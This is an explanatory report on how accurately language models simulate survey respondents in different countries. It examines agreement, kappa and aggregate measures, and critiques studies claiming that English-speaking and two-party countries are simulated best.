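# How accurately language models simulate public opinion in different countries, and whether English-speaking and two-party countries are simulated best

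## Simulated survey respondents and how their accuracy is measured

A simulated respondent is a set of survey answers that a language model produces when a researcher tells it to answer as a particular person, such as a 34-year-old man in Leipzig with a vocational qualification who leans towards the Greens. The results are also called "silicon samples" or "synthetic samples". Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn to predict which words come next from very large amounts of text, including a good deal of what different kinds of people have said about politics, religion and one another. Social scientists have been trying to use this since about 2022, because surveys are slow and expensive, response rates are falling, and some groups hardly take part. If a model could answer as real people would, a researcher could test a questionnaire before paying for interviews,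 or estimate what people missing from a survey might have said.

The method goes back to *Out of One, Many* (2022), in which Argyle, Busby and colleagues tried it on American voters, and much of the later testing has used American data too. In *Representation Bias in Political Sample Simulations with Large Language Models* (2024), Qi, Lyu and Luo compared simulations of the United States, Germany and China and found the American ones the most accurate. They concluded that models do better in English-speaking countries and in two-party systems, where two parties take nearly all the votes. Whether that conclusion holds depends a good deal on the definition of accuracy, which varies among researchers.

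### From a survey row to a simulated answer

The raw material is an ordinary survey file, in which each row is a person and each column a question. The researcher picks the columns that describe the person, turns their codes into sentences, and holds back the column that the model is to predict. The resulting text is the persona prompt. Take an invented case. A row describes an American woman of 52 who finished high school, calls herself a moderate, leans towards the Republican Party, and told the interviewer that she voted for Joe Biden in 2020. The model receives everything except the vote:

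> You are a citizen of the United States. You are a woman aged 52 and you finished high school. Your political views are moderate, and you feel closer to the Republican Party than to the Democratic Party. Which candidate did you vote for in the 2020 presidential election? Reply with the candidate's name only.

Suppose the reply is "Donald Trump", which is a reasonable guess but wrong. The researcher scores this row as a miss and goes on to the next.

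Prompts vary between studies. Argyle and colleagues wrote theirs in the first person and had GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, complete a sentence beginning "In 2016, I voted for". In *United in Diversity?*, a study of the 2024 European Parliament elections, von der Heyde, Haensch and colleagues (2025) named the competing parties in the prompt and added the person's interest in politics, left-right position, and attitude to the European Union. In *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling*, Lam, Voo and Ma (2026) described Singaporeans by fourteen non-political attributes, including the language spoken at home and the parents' education.

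The choice of attributes in the prompt affects accuracy. Party identification, the party a respondent says he or she belongs to or leans towards, is enough to predict most votes wherever people vote as they identify. When Argyle and colleagues removed items from the prompt one or two at a time, GPT-3 could make predictions from either party identification or ideology, but party identification was the better guide. The grammatical person of the prompt seems to matter much less. Wang (2026), in *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*, told one model to be the respondent and then asked the same model to predict the respondent's answers, and got practically the same (very low) accuracy both ways.

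The researcher must then turn the model's output into one of the survey's answer options. One way is to use the probabilities that the model assigns to every possible next word. Argyle and colleagues added up the probabilities of "Trump", "Donald", "republican" and similar words, did the same for Hillary Clinton, rescaled the two sums to add up to 1, and counted anything above 0.50 for Trump as a Trump vote. Other researchers restrict the model to the listed options, let it write freely and then have it classify its own text, or ask it for a percentage for each option.

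These choices affect comparisons between countries. *Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues, 2025) compared eight such methods in some 32 million simulated answers from ten models. It scored them by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and, in the version used, gives every answer option equal weight however few people chose it. Switching from first-word probabilities to a forced choice among the options raised the score by about 0.15 for the 2016 American presidential vote and about 0.24 for the 2017 German federal vote. Other things being equal, then, a researcher who uses first-word probabilities will find a wider gap between the two countries than one who forces a choice. The wording of the answer scale can distort comparisons even more. When the scale was given only as a range of numbers, a model that Wang tested ranked European countries roughly in reverse order on 11 of 42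 questions. On nearly all of those questions, a high number means disagreement or less of something. Labelling the two ends of the scale in words largely fixed this.

Five surveys recur in this literature as the source of the real answers.

- The American National Election Studies (ANES) interview Americans about politics and voting around presidential elections.
- The German Longitudinal Election Study (GLES) is the German counterpart for federal elections.
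- The Zuobiao dataset, which Jennifer Pan and Yiqing Xu used in 2018 to chart Chinese ideology, covers views on political institutions, individual freedom, free markets, traditionalism and nationalism.
- The World Values Survey has run since 1981 with a largely constant questionnaire, and its seventh wave reached 66 countries and regions.
- The European Social Survey puts the same questions to random samples of residents in about thirty countries.

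ANES, GLES and Zuobiao each cover one country and use different questions, so differences in accuracy between them may come from the questions as well as the country. The World Values Survey and the European Social Survey avoid this problem because they use the same questions across countries.

### Default opinions, individual accuracy and aggregate accuracy

Some well-known studies of whose opinions a model reflects use no persona. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) put 1,498 multiple-choice questions from American polls to nine models and compared each model's probabilities over the options with the distribution of the public's answers. Their score is 1 minus how far answers must shift along the scale to turn one distribution into the other, as a fraction of the greatest possible shift. If everybody in a country picks the first of four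 options, a model that puts all its probability on the second scores 1 − 1/3, or 0.67, and one that puts it all on the fourth scores 0.

This score measures the model's default opinion, the one a user gets by asking without further instruction. Santurkar and colleagues separately tested prompts that tell the model to answer as a member of some group, and the results can differ a good deal from the default. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2025) applied the same score to the World Values Survey. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 0.83 for China with no persona and 0.90 when the prompt told it to pretend to be from China. For Germany, the score rose less, from 0.88 to 0.91. A model whose default opinions differ from a country's can therefore still imitate that country fairly well when told to, and a high default score for the United States is not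 evidence that Americans are easy to simulate.

With personas there are two further things to measure, and readers often take one for the other. Individual-level accuracy is how well the simulated answers match the particular people described, row by row. Aggregate accuracy is how well the simulated total or average matches that of the whole survey or election. The total can be right while many of the rows are wrong, because errors in opposite directions cancel. Imagine 100 voters, of whom 50 chose party A and 50 chose party B, and three models that simulate them:

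| Model | A voters given to B | B voters given to A | Individuals right | Simulated result (A–B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 10 | 80 of 100 | 50–50 |
| Y | 25 | 25 | 50 of 100 | 50–50 |
| Z | 10 | 0 | 90 of 100 | 40–60 |

Model Y predicts the election result perfectly, even though it is no better than chance at predicting individuals. Model Z is the most accurate of the three on individuals but gets the election badly wrong. Individual accuracy depends on the sum of the two kinds of error, while the accuracy of the total depends only on the difference between them.

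In *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy*, Qi, Majumdar and Pournaras (2026) had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 vote on behalf of 1,978 ANES respondents from 2016. It got 83.2% of the votes right and about 330 wrong, yet the simulated Democratic share was within 0.1 percentage points of the real one. The errors were systematic. The model put the Democratic share about nine points too low among men and about nine points too high among women, and these errors cancelled out in the total.

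The gap between the two kinds of accuracy can be far wider than that. Across the thirty countries of the European Social Survey, Wang found a moderate correlation between simulated and real country averages (0.44 for the typical question, with the better of two models) but almost none between simulated and real individuals within a country (0.03). A country's rank on one measure was also no useful guide to its rank on the other. Switzerland scored well above Israel on average answers but well below it on individual ones. These were small models, and larger ones with more political information in the prompt would probably do better on individuals. Still, which country models simulate best may depend on the measure.

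Simulated respondents can match a group's average answer even when they don't match its individual members. The most convincing explanation seems to come from Suchecki and Florès (2026), who argue in *Answering the persona, not the person* that models give the typical answer for a kind of person. They built 14,000 simulated respondents, each from one real participant in the European Social Survey, and compared every simulated answer with that participant's own answer and with an estimate of the average answer among people with the same profile. The correlation with the profile's average was 0.59 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.55 for OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, while the correlation with the actual person was only 0.28 and 0.26. Real people's answers correlated only 0.44 with the average for their own profile, so the models gave the typical answer more reliably than real people did.

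Simulated answers also vary less than real ones, a side effect called variance compression. When Lam and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 on the Singapore sample of the World Values Survey, almost every simulated respondent agreed that immigration fills important job vacancies. The real average was 1.24 on a scale from 0 for "disagree" to 2 for "agree", so many Singaporeans did not agree. Across all 27 questions, the simulated averages differed from the real ones by about 0.4 standard deviations, and simulated respondents matched their real counterparts' answers only about 40% of the time.

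Sometimes only aggregate accuracy can be measured. Von der Heyde and colleagues built their personas from a mid-2023 survey and had the models predict an election held in June 2024, so they could check the predictions only against the official results, not individual votes. Errors in such a test can combine the model's mistakes with voters' changes of mind in the intervening year and differences between the survey sample and the electorate. With past elections, the result may have been in the model's training data, and the model may simply reproduce it. This report calls that outcome recall, and a correct total produced this way is not evidence that the model can simulate voters.

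### Agreement, chance and the number of parties

The most common measure of individual-level accuracy is the agreement score, the share of respondents whose simulated answer matches their real one. Qi, Lyu and Luo used it for all their comparisons. It is easy to understand, but it doesn't correct for matches that occur by chance. In a country where 60% of people vote for the same party, a model that predicts that party for everyone scores 0.60 without distinguishing between voters at all.

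Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement is the agreement score. Chance agreement is the share of real respondents who chose an answer option times the share of simulated respondents who chose it, summed over all options. For the model that always names the biggest party, this is 0.60 × 1 + 0.40 × 0 = 0.60, the same as its observed agreement, so kappa is 0. A perfect match gives a kappa of 1, and a model that does worse than chance gets a negative value.

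Now take two countries. In one of them two parties have half the vote each. In the other there are six parties, with 35, 20, 15, 12, 10 and 8% of the vote. Assume that the model gets these totals right in both places. Chance agreement in the two-party country is 0.50 × 0.50 + 0.50 × 0.50 = 0.50. In the six-party country the same sum comes to about 0.22. Finally, let the model be equally skilful in both, with a kappa of 0.60. Turning the formula round, the agreement score is chance agreement plus kappa times what chance leaves over:

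| | Two equal parties | Six parties |
|---|---|---|
| Chance agreement | 0.50 | 0.22 |
| Kappa | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Agreement score | 0.50 + 0.60 × 0.50 = 0.80 | 0.22 + 0.60 × 0.78 ≈ 0.69 |

The model's agreement score is eleven points higher in the two-party country, although it simulates voters there no better. To reach an agreement score of 0.80 in the six-party country, the model would need a kappa of 0.74. A lower agreement score in a multiparty system, where three or more parties win substantial shares of the vote, therefore does not by itself show that the model simulates voters there less accurately.

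The assumed figures are plausible. For the 2016 election, Argyle and colleagues reported an agreement score of 0.87 and a kappa of 0.73, which implies chance agreement of about 0.52, very close to the textbook two-party value. Ahnert and colleagues tested an American vote question with three options (Clinton, Trump and not voting) and a German one with nine options in 2017 and ten in 2025. They also measured chance agreement directly by randomly shuffling the real answers among respondents and scoring the result as if a model had produced it.

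Kappa can be misleading when nearly everyone in a group votes the same way. In Argyle and colleagues' study, simulated and real votes agreed for 97% of Black respondents in 2012, yet kappa was only 0.31. Almost all of these respondents had voted for Barack Obama, so the agreement expected by chance was already about 96%, and kappa depended on the few who had not. Argyle and colleagues warn against relying on kappa in such cases. This form of kappa also treats all errors as equally serious. Predicting that a German conservative voter chose the liberals counts as just as wrong as predicting that they chose the far left.

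Kappa also does not adjust for how predictable people are, which matters more when comparing countries. If nearly everyone who leans Republican votes Republican, while Germans who lean towards one party quite often vote for another, the same persona prompt gives more information about the vote in the United States, and any prediction method will have a higher kappa there. Ahnert and colleagues dealt with this by fitting a conventional statistical model to the same survey data and treating its score as the highest that could be expected from the persona. The gap between a language model's score and this maximum is a fairer measure of the model's skill in a given country than the agreement score or kappa alone.

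## Americans, Germans and Chinese compared

Qi, Lyu and Luo reached their conclusion about English-speaking countries and two-party systems with GPT-3.5-Turbo, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT at the time. They first instructed it to imagine being a citizen of the country in question. The persona prompt then gave race, gender, age, highest degree, income, religious beliefs, ideology and party alignment, and for Americans it ended by asking whom the person would vote for in the 2020 election. Qi, Lyu and Luo compared votes in the United States and Germany, and opinions in the United States and China, so no test covered all three countries. China had no votes to simulate because it holds no competitive national elections.

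They define representation bias as simulations being significantly better for some groups than for others, and they distinguish three types. Type 1 favours English-speaking countries, Type 2 favours some demographic groups over others, and Type 3 favours democracies over autocracies. They mention the number of parties only in the results, to interpret the American lead over Germany, and not in any of these definitions. They report no significance tests in the text, although their definition requires significantly better performance.

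### Votes in the United States and Germany

GPT-3.5-Turbo predicted American votes very well, with agreement scores of 0.958 for Democrats and 0.899 for Republicans. In Germany, the score was above 0.80 for the Christian Democrats (CDU/CSU), the Social Democrats (SPD) and the far-right Alternative for Germany (AfD), but much lower for the liberal FDP, the Greens and the Left.

The American figures are weaker evidence of the model's skill than they appear, because the persona stated the party and, as Qi, Lyu and Luo point out, Americans consistently vote for their own party. A rule that copied the party from the persona into the vote would also have scored high. The researchers tested neither such a rule nor a conventional statistical model, so what the language model adds is unknown.

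In 2025 Qi and co-authors published a new version in the companion proceedings of the ACM Web Conference, testing seven models from different cultural backgrounds. Votes were still easier to simulate than opinions, and accuracy was still highest in English-speaking democracies with two-party systems. The cultural background of a model's developers also made a significant difference to its accuracy. The American lead is therefore unlikely to be a quirk of GPT-3.5-Turbo. Testing more models does not show what causes the lead, however, because the American, German and Chinese surveys were the same as before. The new version also uses broader categories of bias, replacing the language of the country with "societal and cultural contexts" and the contrast between democracy and autocracy with "political institutions", which can include party systems.

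### Language or party system

The United States is English-speaking and has two main parties, and Germany differs on both counts. If a model simulates Americans more accurately than Germans, the reason could be the language, the party system, both, or another difference, such as how much has been written about each country's elections. A researcher who compares only these two countries cannot tell which explanation is right, even with more respondents or models.

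Separating the effect of language from that of the party system would take at least two more kinds of country, an English-speaking one with a multiparty system and a non-English-speaking one dominated by two parties. New Zealand could be the first, as its electoral law is modelled on Germany's. South Korea could be the second, as two candidates took over 96% of the vote in its 2022 presidential election. If language matters, simulation accuracy for New Zealand should be close to that for the United States, and accuracy for South Korea close to that for Germany. If the party system matters instead, New Zealand should be closer to Germany and South Korea closer to the United States. Qi, Lyu and Luo tested neither kind of country, so their claims about "English-speaking countries" and "bipartisan systems" both generalise from the United States alone.

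"Language" is also ambiguous here, since it can mean the language of the country, the prompt or the training text. Qi, Lyu and Luo print only one prompt, in English, and describe no German or Chinese version. Their explanation is that the training text is mostly English. That is plausible, but they did not vary the training text or measure how much of it was about each country.

The German results give a reason to doubt that language explains much of the gap. The model predicted SPD voters far better than Green voters, although both groups speak the same language and vote in the same system, so something other than language must account for that difference. The three parties above 0.80 trail the American Republicans by less than ten points, so a good part of the overall American lead must come from the low scores for the FDP, the Greens and the Left. Chance agreement may account for some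 of the rest.

Qi, Lyu and Luo attribute the model's errors to coalition politics. German parties usually govern in coalitions, so voters may have reasons to support a party other than their own, which the model fails to predict. Germans cast one vote for a local candidate and another for a party list, and a party with less than 5% of the list votes usually gets no seats. A Christian Democrat who wants the FDP as a coalition partner may therefore give it the list vote. The model predicts a CDU/CSU vote for this person and so misclassifies an FDP voter. Such errors lower the score for FDP voters without changing the score for CDU/CSU voters, which fits the results.

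But the same pattern can arise without any strategic voting. If 100 left-of-centre Germans have identical personas and no party identification, and 45 vote for the SPD, 35 for the Greens and 20 for the Left, no method can do better than to predict SPD for all of them. That prediction scores 1.00 among the SPD voters and 0 among the others, even though all 100 voted for the party they liked best. Small parties with larger neighbours will therefore nearly always look hard to predict when scores are broken down by party. The AfD's high score is also consistent with this, because a persona far to the right has few other parties to choose from.

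Comparing the model's accuracy on German respondents who voted for the party they identify with and on those who did not would help to decide between the two accounts. If the model failed mainly on the second group, divided loyalties would be the problem, and a further question about coalition preferences could show whether those respondents voted strategically. If it also failed on people who identify with the FDP and voted for it, the model would be failing to use information in the prompt. Qi, Lyu and Luo report no such comparison, so strategic voting remains a conjecture.

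It is also not entirely clear what the model was told about the Germans. Qi, Lyu and Luo do not list the German persona fields or say which German election they simulated. They do write that ideology and party membership alone are not enough to predict a German vote, which implies that the German personas included both. If so, the simplest explanation of the result is that party identification predicts the vote better in the United States than in Germany, and Qi, Lyu and Luo come close to saying this in their conclusion. If the personas did not include both, the comparison would be badly lopsided.

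### Opinions in the United States and China

In the second comparison, GPT-3.5-Turbo simulated opinions much less accurately than votes in both countries. It did better on Americans than on Chinese, for whom the agreement score was close to that of random guessing. Qi, Lyu and Luo attribute this difference to the predominance of English in the training text and the Western background of the developers, and conclude that models simulate democracies better than authoritarian regimes.

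However, the two sets of questions had little in common. The American questions covered immigration, gun control, abortion, climate change and whether businesses may refuse to serve same-sex couples. The Chinese questions, from Zuobiao, covered ideology more broadly. Democrats and Republicans publicly disagree on most of the American topics, so knowing a person's party helps a good deal to predict their answers, whereas China has no pair of competing parties to provide a similar clue.

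The wording of such questions is available from a follow-up with the same surveys and the same first author. Qi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Is DeepSeek a New Voice Among LLMs in Public Opinion Simulation?*, compared Chinese and American models, and they print every question and list the persona fields for both countries. The two halves of their test differed in almost every respect:

| | American half | Chinese half |
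|---|---|---|
| People | 2,457 ANES respondents, 2020 | 2,000 drawn at random from the Zuobiao data |
| Persona | race, gender, age, education, income, religion, ideology, party | gender, age, education, income |
| Example question | Should the government make it harder or easier to buy a gun? | Do rich people deserve better medical services? |
| Answer options | three, and two for one question | four |
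| Expected score from guessing evenly | 0.37 | 0.25 |

The last row alone gives the Americans an advantage of about twelve points, but the personas matter more. Qi, Huang and colleagues justify the shorter Chinese persona by the social context: about 91% of Chinese people are Han and few identify with a religion, so race and religion distinguish people less there than in the United States. That is a reasonable explanation for leaving out race and religion, but ideology is missing because of the survey data. Pan and Xu report in *China's Ideological Spectrum* that the Zuobiao website asked for gender, year of birth, education and income, and otherwise recorded only the internet address, from which they worked out the location. The 2024 study used the same data, so its Chinese personas cannot have included a party or a self-declared ideology. The model therefore had to guess Chinese respondents'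 politics from four facts, while the American personas included their politics.

Qi, Huang and colleagues give detailed breakdowns for two questions, and the results for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, show how much the head start from having fewer answer options matters. Combining the subgroups gives an agreement score of about 0.38 on abortion in the United States and about 0.30 on medical services for the rich in China. The American score is eight points higher, but the abortion question had three options and the Chinese one four, so both scores are about five points above even guessing. Two questions prove little, especially as Qi, Huang and colleagues chose them because the models disagreed on them, but they suggest that a raw gap between the two countries can disappear once the number of options is taken into account. GPT-4o also predicted the abortion answers of only 22% of Democrats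 correctly, so stating a person's party does not guarantee an accurate prediction of their opinions.

The people in the Zuobiao data are unusual, too. Graduate students and researchers at Peking University set up the website in 2007 as a kind of political compass, and it spread among students through bulletin boards and word of mouth. The site kept answers only from people who responded to all 50 statements. Pan and Xu analysed the 460,532 people who completed it between 2012 and 2014. Most were young men, 21% were in Beijing, and about a tenth were outside mainland China. For their main analysis, Pan and Xu drew a sample of 10,000 that matched the urban population by province, age and gender. Qi, Huang and colleagues instead drew people from the data at random, and 83% of their sample had a college degree.

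A model told to answer as a 25-year-old Chinese citizen with a degree and a low income may therefore represent such people accurately in general, but not the ones who sought out a website about politics. In that case the low score would reflect the sample. As Pan and Xu argue, the site could ask questions that officially approved surveys leave out, and people who take part by choice are probably more candid. But a volunteer sample is still a poor basis for comparison with ANES, which recruits its respondents by random sampling.

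Evidence also suggests that Chinese opinions are harder to predict by any method. Pan and Xu reduced each answer to agree or disagree, then predicted it from the person's position on a single underlying scale calculated from all 50 answers. They were right 69% of the time, compared with 61% when they used only the average answer to each question. They cite similar analyses of American policy opinions that reach 79%. The questions differ, so the ten-point gap is only a rough guide. But if a person's other opinions are less useful for predicting the next one in China, then age, gender, education and income are probably less useful too, and a language model should score lower there even if it had equally good information about both countries.

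### The same questions for Americans and Chinese

*Donald Trumps in the Virtual Polls* (Jiang, Wei and Zhang, 2024) made a fairer comparison by describing Americans and Chinese in the same way. It used GPT-4o to simulate 2,507 Americans and 2,429 Chinese from the seventh wave of the World Values Survey. Each persona included age, gender, state or province, education, marital status, occupation and income, but not party or ideology. The prompt set the year as 2017.

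The questions covered social values, trust in other people and whether certain acts are ever justifiable, and two were factual questions about international organisations. Jiang and colleagues publish the real and simulated averages for each question. The table below, calculated from those figures, shows the typical gap between the real and simulated averages, excluding the factual questions.

| Questions | Scale | Average error, United States | Average error, China |
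|---|---|---|---|
| Social values (9) | 1 to 5 | 0.86 | 0.32 |
| Trust (6) | 1 to 4 | 0.41 | 0.06 |
| Justifiable acts (8) | 1 to 10 | 0.87 | 0.96 |

GPT-4o no longer simulates Americans more accurately, and on social values and trust its averages are much closer to the truth for the Chinese. Its error was smaller for the Chinese average than for the American one on 18 of the 23 questions. The largest American error was on the statement that work is a duty towards society. Real Americans leaned towards agreement, averaging 2.4, while the simulated ones averaged 4.9, almost all disagreeing strongly. The largest Chinese error was on how justifiable homosexuality is, which simulated Chinese respondents rated 5.7 out of 10 and real ones 2.3.

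Jiang and colleagues think that the model portrays Americans as more progressive than they are, and several answers fit this. Simulated Americans were much more willing than real ones to say that homosexual couples make equally good parents, and to reject the idea that men have more right to a job when jobs are scarce. But they were less trusting of people of other religions and nationalities, averaging 2.9 against 2.2 for real Americans. Jiang and colleagues write that the model overestimated this trust, although a higher number means less trust on the scale in their prompt.

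The American errors may be large because the personas don't state a party. Americans disagree along party lines about many of these social questions, and a persona with no party or ideology gives the model little basis for choosing a side. If the model then chooses the progressive side for most people, the simulated average moves a long way. This would also explain why the United States seems so easy to simulate when personas state a party. Jiang and colleagues did not test personas that included party, so this is only a guess, but it would be easy to check.

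These are errors in averages, and Jiang and colleagues give no agreement scores for individuals. Their closest measure compares how answers correlate among real and simulated respondents. They checked the direction and statistical significance of the correlations for 51 pairs of questions on values and trust. In the American sample, three pairs had a correlation that was significant in one group but not the other. In the Chinese sample, five pairs did, and two more had correlations that ran in opposite directions. By this measure, the simulation was slightly more accurate for Americans, but the difference was much smaller than the one Qi, Lyu and Luo found.

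GPT-4o also distorted the differences between Americans and Chinese. On all nine questions about social values it got the direction right, but on eight it made the difference too large. On work as a duty, for example, the real gap was 0.4 points and the simulated gap was 3.2. On trust it mostly made the differences too small. Americans trust people of another religion more than Chinese people do, by 0.8 points on a four-point scale, but the simulated difference was under 0.1. On justifiable acts the simulation preserved only three of the eight real differences.

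### The forecast of the 2024 American election

Jiang and colleagues also had GPT-4o vote in American presidential elections as 6,571 respondents to the 2020 ANES. These personas added religion, ethnicity and attention to politics, but again left out party and ideology. China has no equivalent election, so the exercise doesn't directly measure the gap between the two countries, but it does show how much a model can infer from American electoral history.

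Jiang and colleagues used two prompts. The first told GPT-4o to act as the voter, and it got the winner wrong in eight states for both 2016 and 2020. The second also told it to consider how the state usually votes, and the errors fell to two states for 2016 (Michigan and Florida) and one for 2020 (Arizona). GPT-4o's training data ran to October 2023 and included both results, so the improvement may have come from memorized outcomes. A third method combined the simulated vote shares from the first prompt with each state's past results. Jiang and colleagues adjusted the weights until the method produced the correct winners. Past results received most of the weight, with 80% in the 2024 forecast.

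That forecast was complete by October 30, 2024, about a week before the vote. All three methods predicted that Donald Trump would win with about 300 of the 538 electoral votes, and he won with 312. The forecast deserves some credit because polls at the time showed a very close race.

The state results were less accurate. With the second prompt, the model gave Georgia, Michigan and Nevada to Kamala Harris, but Trump won all three. Its vote shares were also far off. It had 98% of Californians voting for Harris, who got about 58% there, and nobody voting for her in Alaska, Montana or South Dakota. More than a third of the simulated votes in California must therefore have been wrong. The model had mostly assigned people to the party that usually wins their state, which predicts state winners well but simulates individual voters poorly. Its record on state winners isn't hard to match, since a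 forecaster who copied the 2016 map would have missed only Nevada.

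## Six countries compared on one World Values Survey question

Comparing more countries can separate some of the possible causes of the American advantage. In *Performance and biases of Large Language Models in public opinion simulation*, Qu and Wang (2024) compared the United States, Sweden, Brazil, Japan, Singapore and South Africa. They conclude in their abstract that models perform better in "Western, English-speaking, and developed nations". A different Wang repeats that summary in the study of thirty European countries.

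The six-country comparison uses a single question, whether protecting the environment or economic growth should have priority. Qu and Wang simulated voting only for the United States, so they have no direct evidence on whether models do better in countries with two main parties. They list three advantages in their summary, but their figures support the one for Western countries far better than the one for English-speaking countries.

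### The personas and prompts

Qu and Wang used GPT-3.5 Turbo, as Qi, Lyu and Luo did in the same year. The real answers come from the sixth wave of the World Values Survey, with interviews in Japan in 2010, the United States and Sweden in 2011, Singapore in 2012, South Africa in 2013 and Brazil in 2014. The persona prompt gave the respondent's ethnicity, sex, age, education and self-described social class.

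For the environmental question, Qu and Wang also selected five facts about each respondent: membership in an environmental organisation, donations to ecological organisations, participation in environmental demonstrations, confidence in environmental organisations, and the importance the respondent places on looking after the environment. The model could choose the environment, growth, or neither.

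The prompts for Sweden, Brazil and Japan were in Swedish, Portuguese and Japanese, with wording from the survey's questionnaires. The prompts for the other three countries were in English. Qu and Wang told the model to reason before answering and to avoid politically correct answers. They simulated every respondent 100 times and averaged the results. The repetition removes most of the model's random variation, but it adds no respondents, countries or questions.

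### Agreement in the six countries

Qu and Wang's main measure is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement. They state kappa in the text for the United States, Japan and South Africa. The other three values in the table, marked ≈, are estimates calculated from their reported correlations between kappa and country characteristics.

| Country | Western | Developed | English-speaking | Kappa |
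|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | yes | yes | yes | 0.239 |
| Sweden | yes | yes | no | ≈ 0.185 |
| Singapore | no | yes | yes | ≈ 0.054 |
| Brazil | no | no | no | ≈ 0.036 |
| Japan | no | yes | no | 0.024 |
| South Africa | no | no | yes | 0.006 |

The kappas for Sweden, Singapore and Brazil can be estimated because the other three kappas are known and the three correlations give three equations. The equations have a second solution, in which Singapore and Brazil have small negative kappas, but it doesn't fit the text, which identifies Japan and South Africa as the low scorers. Sweden's kappa is about 0.18 in both solutions.

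Even the American score of 0.239 is low. Qu and Wang call it moderate, but it is only "fair" on Landis and Koch's scale, the usual one for describing kappa, where "moderate" starts at 0.41. On McHugh's stricter scale, set out in *Evaluating inter-rater reliability*, 0.21 to 0.39 is minimal agreement and anything up to 0.20 is none. By that standard, the simulated and real answers agreed minimally for the United States and not at all for the other five countries.

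If a population splits evenly between two answers and the model gets that split right, guessing would match 50 people in 100. The model would match 62 at a kappa of 0.239, 59 at Sweden's 0.185, and 51 at Japan's 0.024.

### Western culture, development and English

To explain the differences, Qu and Wang coded each country 1 or 0 on the three characteristics in the table and correlated the codes with kappa. The averages below use the estimated kappas.

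| Characteristic | Average kappa with it | Average kappa without it | Correlation with kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.971 |
| Developed | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.557 |
| English-speaking | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.101 |

With so few countries, large correlations easily arise by chance. A correlation across n countries is significant at the 5% level if it exceeds t/√(t² + n − 2), where t is the critical value of Student's t distribution with n − 2 degrees of freedom. For six countries t is 2.78, so the threshold is about 0.81. The correlation for Western culture is above this threshold, the one for development is well below it, and the one for English is close to zero.

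The English result deserves more attention than Qu and Wang give it, because their countries include three pairs with the same codes for culture and development but different codes for language. The United States is ahead of Sweden by about 0.05, and Singapore is ahead of Japan by about 0.03, but South Africa is behind Brazil by about 0.03. The average advantage for the English-speaking country is under 0.02, roughly a tenth of the gap between Western and non-Western countries. It is this small even though the English-speaking countries had their prompts in English, which should, if anything, have helped them, since GPT-3.5 had by far the most training text in English.

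Qu and Wang acknowledge in their discussion that culture matters most and language least. But their abstract lists English alongside the other two factors, so readers who see only the abstract will come away with a finding that the data hardly support.

The 95% confidence interval around a correlation of 0.101 from six countries runs from about −0.77 to 0.84, so the comparison could have missed a strong effect of language in either direction. The language coding is also crude. English is the first language of only about one in ten South Africans, and a model's training data could include a great deal about them and little about the rest.

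Development is hard to separate from culture because both Western countries are also developed. If only Western culture mattered, this overlap would still produce a correlation of about 0.49 between development and kappa, and the actual correlation is 0.557. Among the four non-Western countries, kappa averages about 0.04 in the two developed ones and about 0.02 in the two developing ones, so development explains very little beyond what Western culture already explains.

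The evidence for a Western advantage is better, though weaker than a correlation of 0.971 suggests. It rests on the United States and Sweden having the two highest scores. There are 15 ways to pick two countries out of six, so the two Western countries would rank highest about 7% of the time even if accuracy were unrelated to being Western. The usual significance test makes the evidence look stronger because it assumes normally distributed scores, and these fall into two clusters. The correlation also depends on the measure. It is 0.942 for Cramér's V, which rates association from 0 to 1, but 0.789 for the plain agreement score, just under the significance threshold.

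Sweden is the most informative case for whether English-speaking and two-party countries are simulated best. It is neither, yet its score is much closer to that of the United States than to any other country's. For simulating attitudes, then, neither English nor two-party politics seems necessary for a score near the American one. This result is only weak evidence about how well models simulate votes, because party systems bear only indirectly on a question about the environment.

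Qu and Wang attribute the Western advantage to training text in which Western cultures predominate, but they did not measure that text. Their closest test was to tell the model that American respondents were Japanese and ask how they would vote. The model's answers agreed poorly with the Americans' own answers on all three measures, which Qu and Wang see as evidence that the model adjusts its answers to the country. The result shows that the country label matters, but it doesn't show whether the answers became more Japanese, because Qu and Wang scored them against the Americans' answers.

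Wang ran a fuller version of this test by giving respondents from all thirty European countries a wrong nationality in the prompt. On questions where a higher number means more of the thing asked about, the typical correlation between simulated and real country averages was 0.34, compared with 0.40 when the prompt named no country. The answers matched the country named in the prompt barely better than they matched the respondents' real country. Naming a country can therefore change a model's answers without making them accurate for that country.

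### Votes and environmental choices in the United States

Qu and Wang ran several further tests on Americans only. They also broke the environmental results down by sex, ethnicity, age, class and education. One test compared environmental choices with votes. The vote question asked which party the person would support if there were an election tomorrow, so the model could not repeat a result from its training data. To make the two questions comparable, Qu and Wang kept only people who had chosen either the environment or growth, and either the Democrats or the Republicans.

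| Question | Extra information in the persona | Kappa | Agreement score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment or growth | five environmental items | 0.270 | 66.8% |
| Environment or growth | none | 0.000 | 38.1% |
| Democrat or Republican | left-right position | 0.306 | 65.9% |
| Democrat or Republican | none | 0.145 | 54.7% |

Qu and Wang conclude that votes are easier to simulate. That is clearly true when the model is given no extra information. With extra information, the lead is small and the plain agreement score is a point lower for votes, though one item about ideology helped about as much as five about the environment.

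In the second row, kappa is exactly zero and Cramér's V is missing, which happens when a model gives everyone the same answer. That answer matched 38% of respondents, so a model that always gave the opposite answer would have matched 62%. With all five environmental items in the persona, GPT-3.5 matched 67%. Even in the country it simulated best, then, it beat a rule that ignores the persona by only five points.

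Age, sex, class, education and ethnicity thus did not help the model predict answers to this question. The American score in the six-country comparison very probably comes almost entirely from the environmental items, which suggests another explanation for the ranking. People who donate to environmental groups or march with them may put the environment before growth more consistently in the United States and Sweden than in Japan or South Africa. Qu and Wang report no conventional statistical benchmark that would test this.

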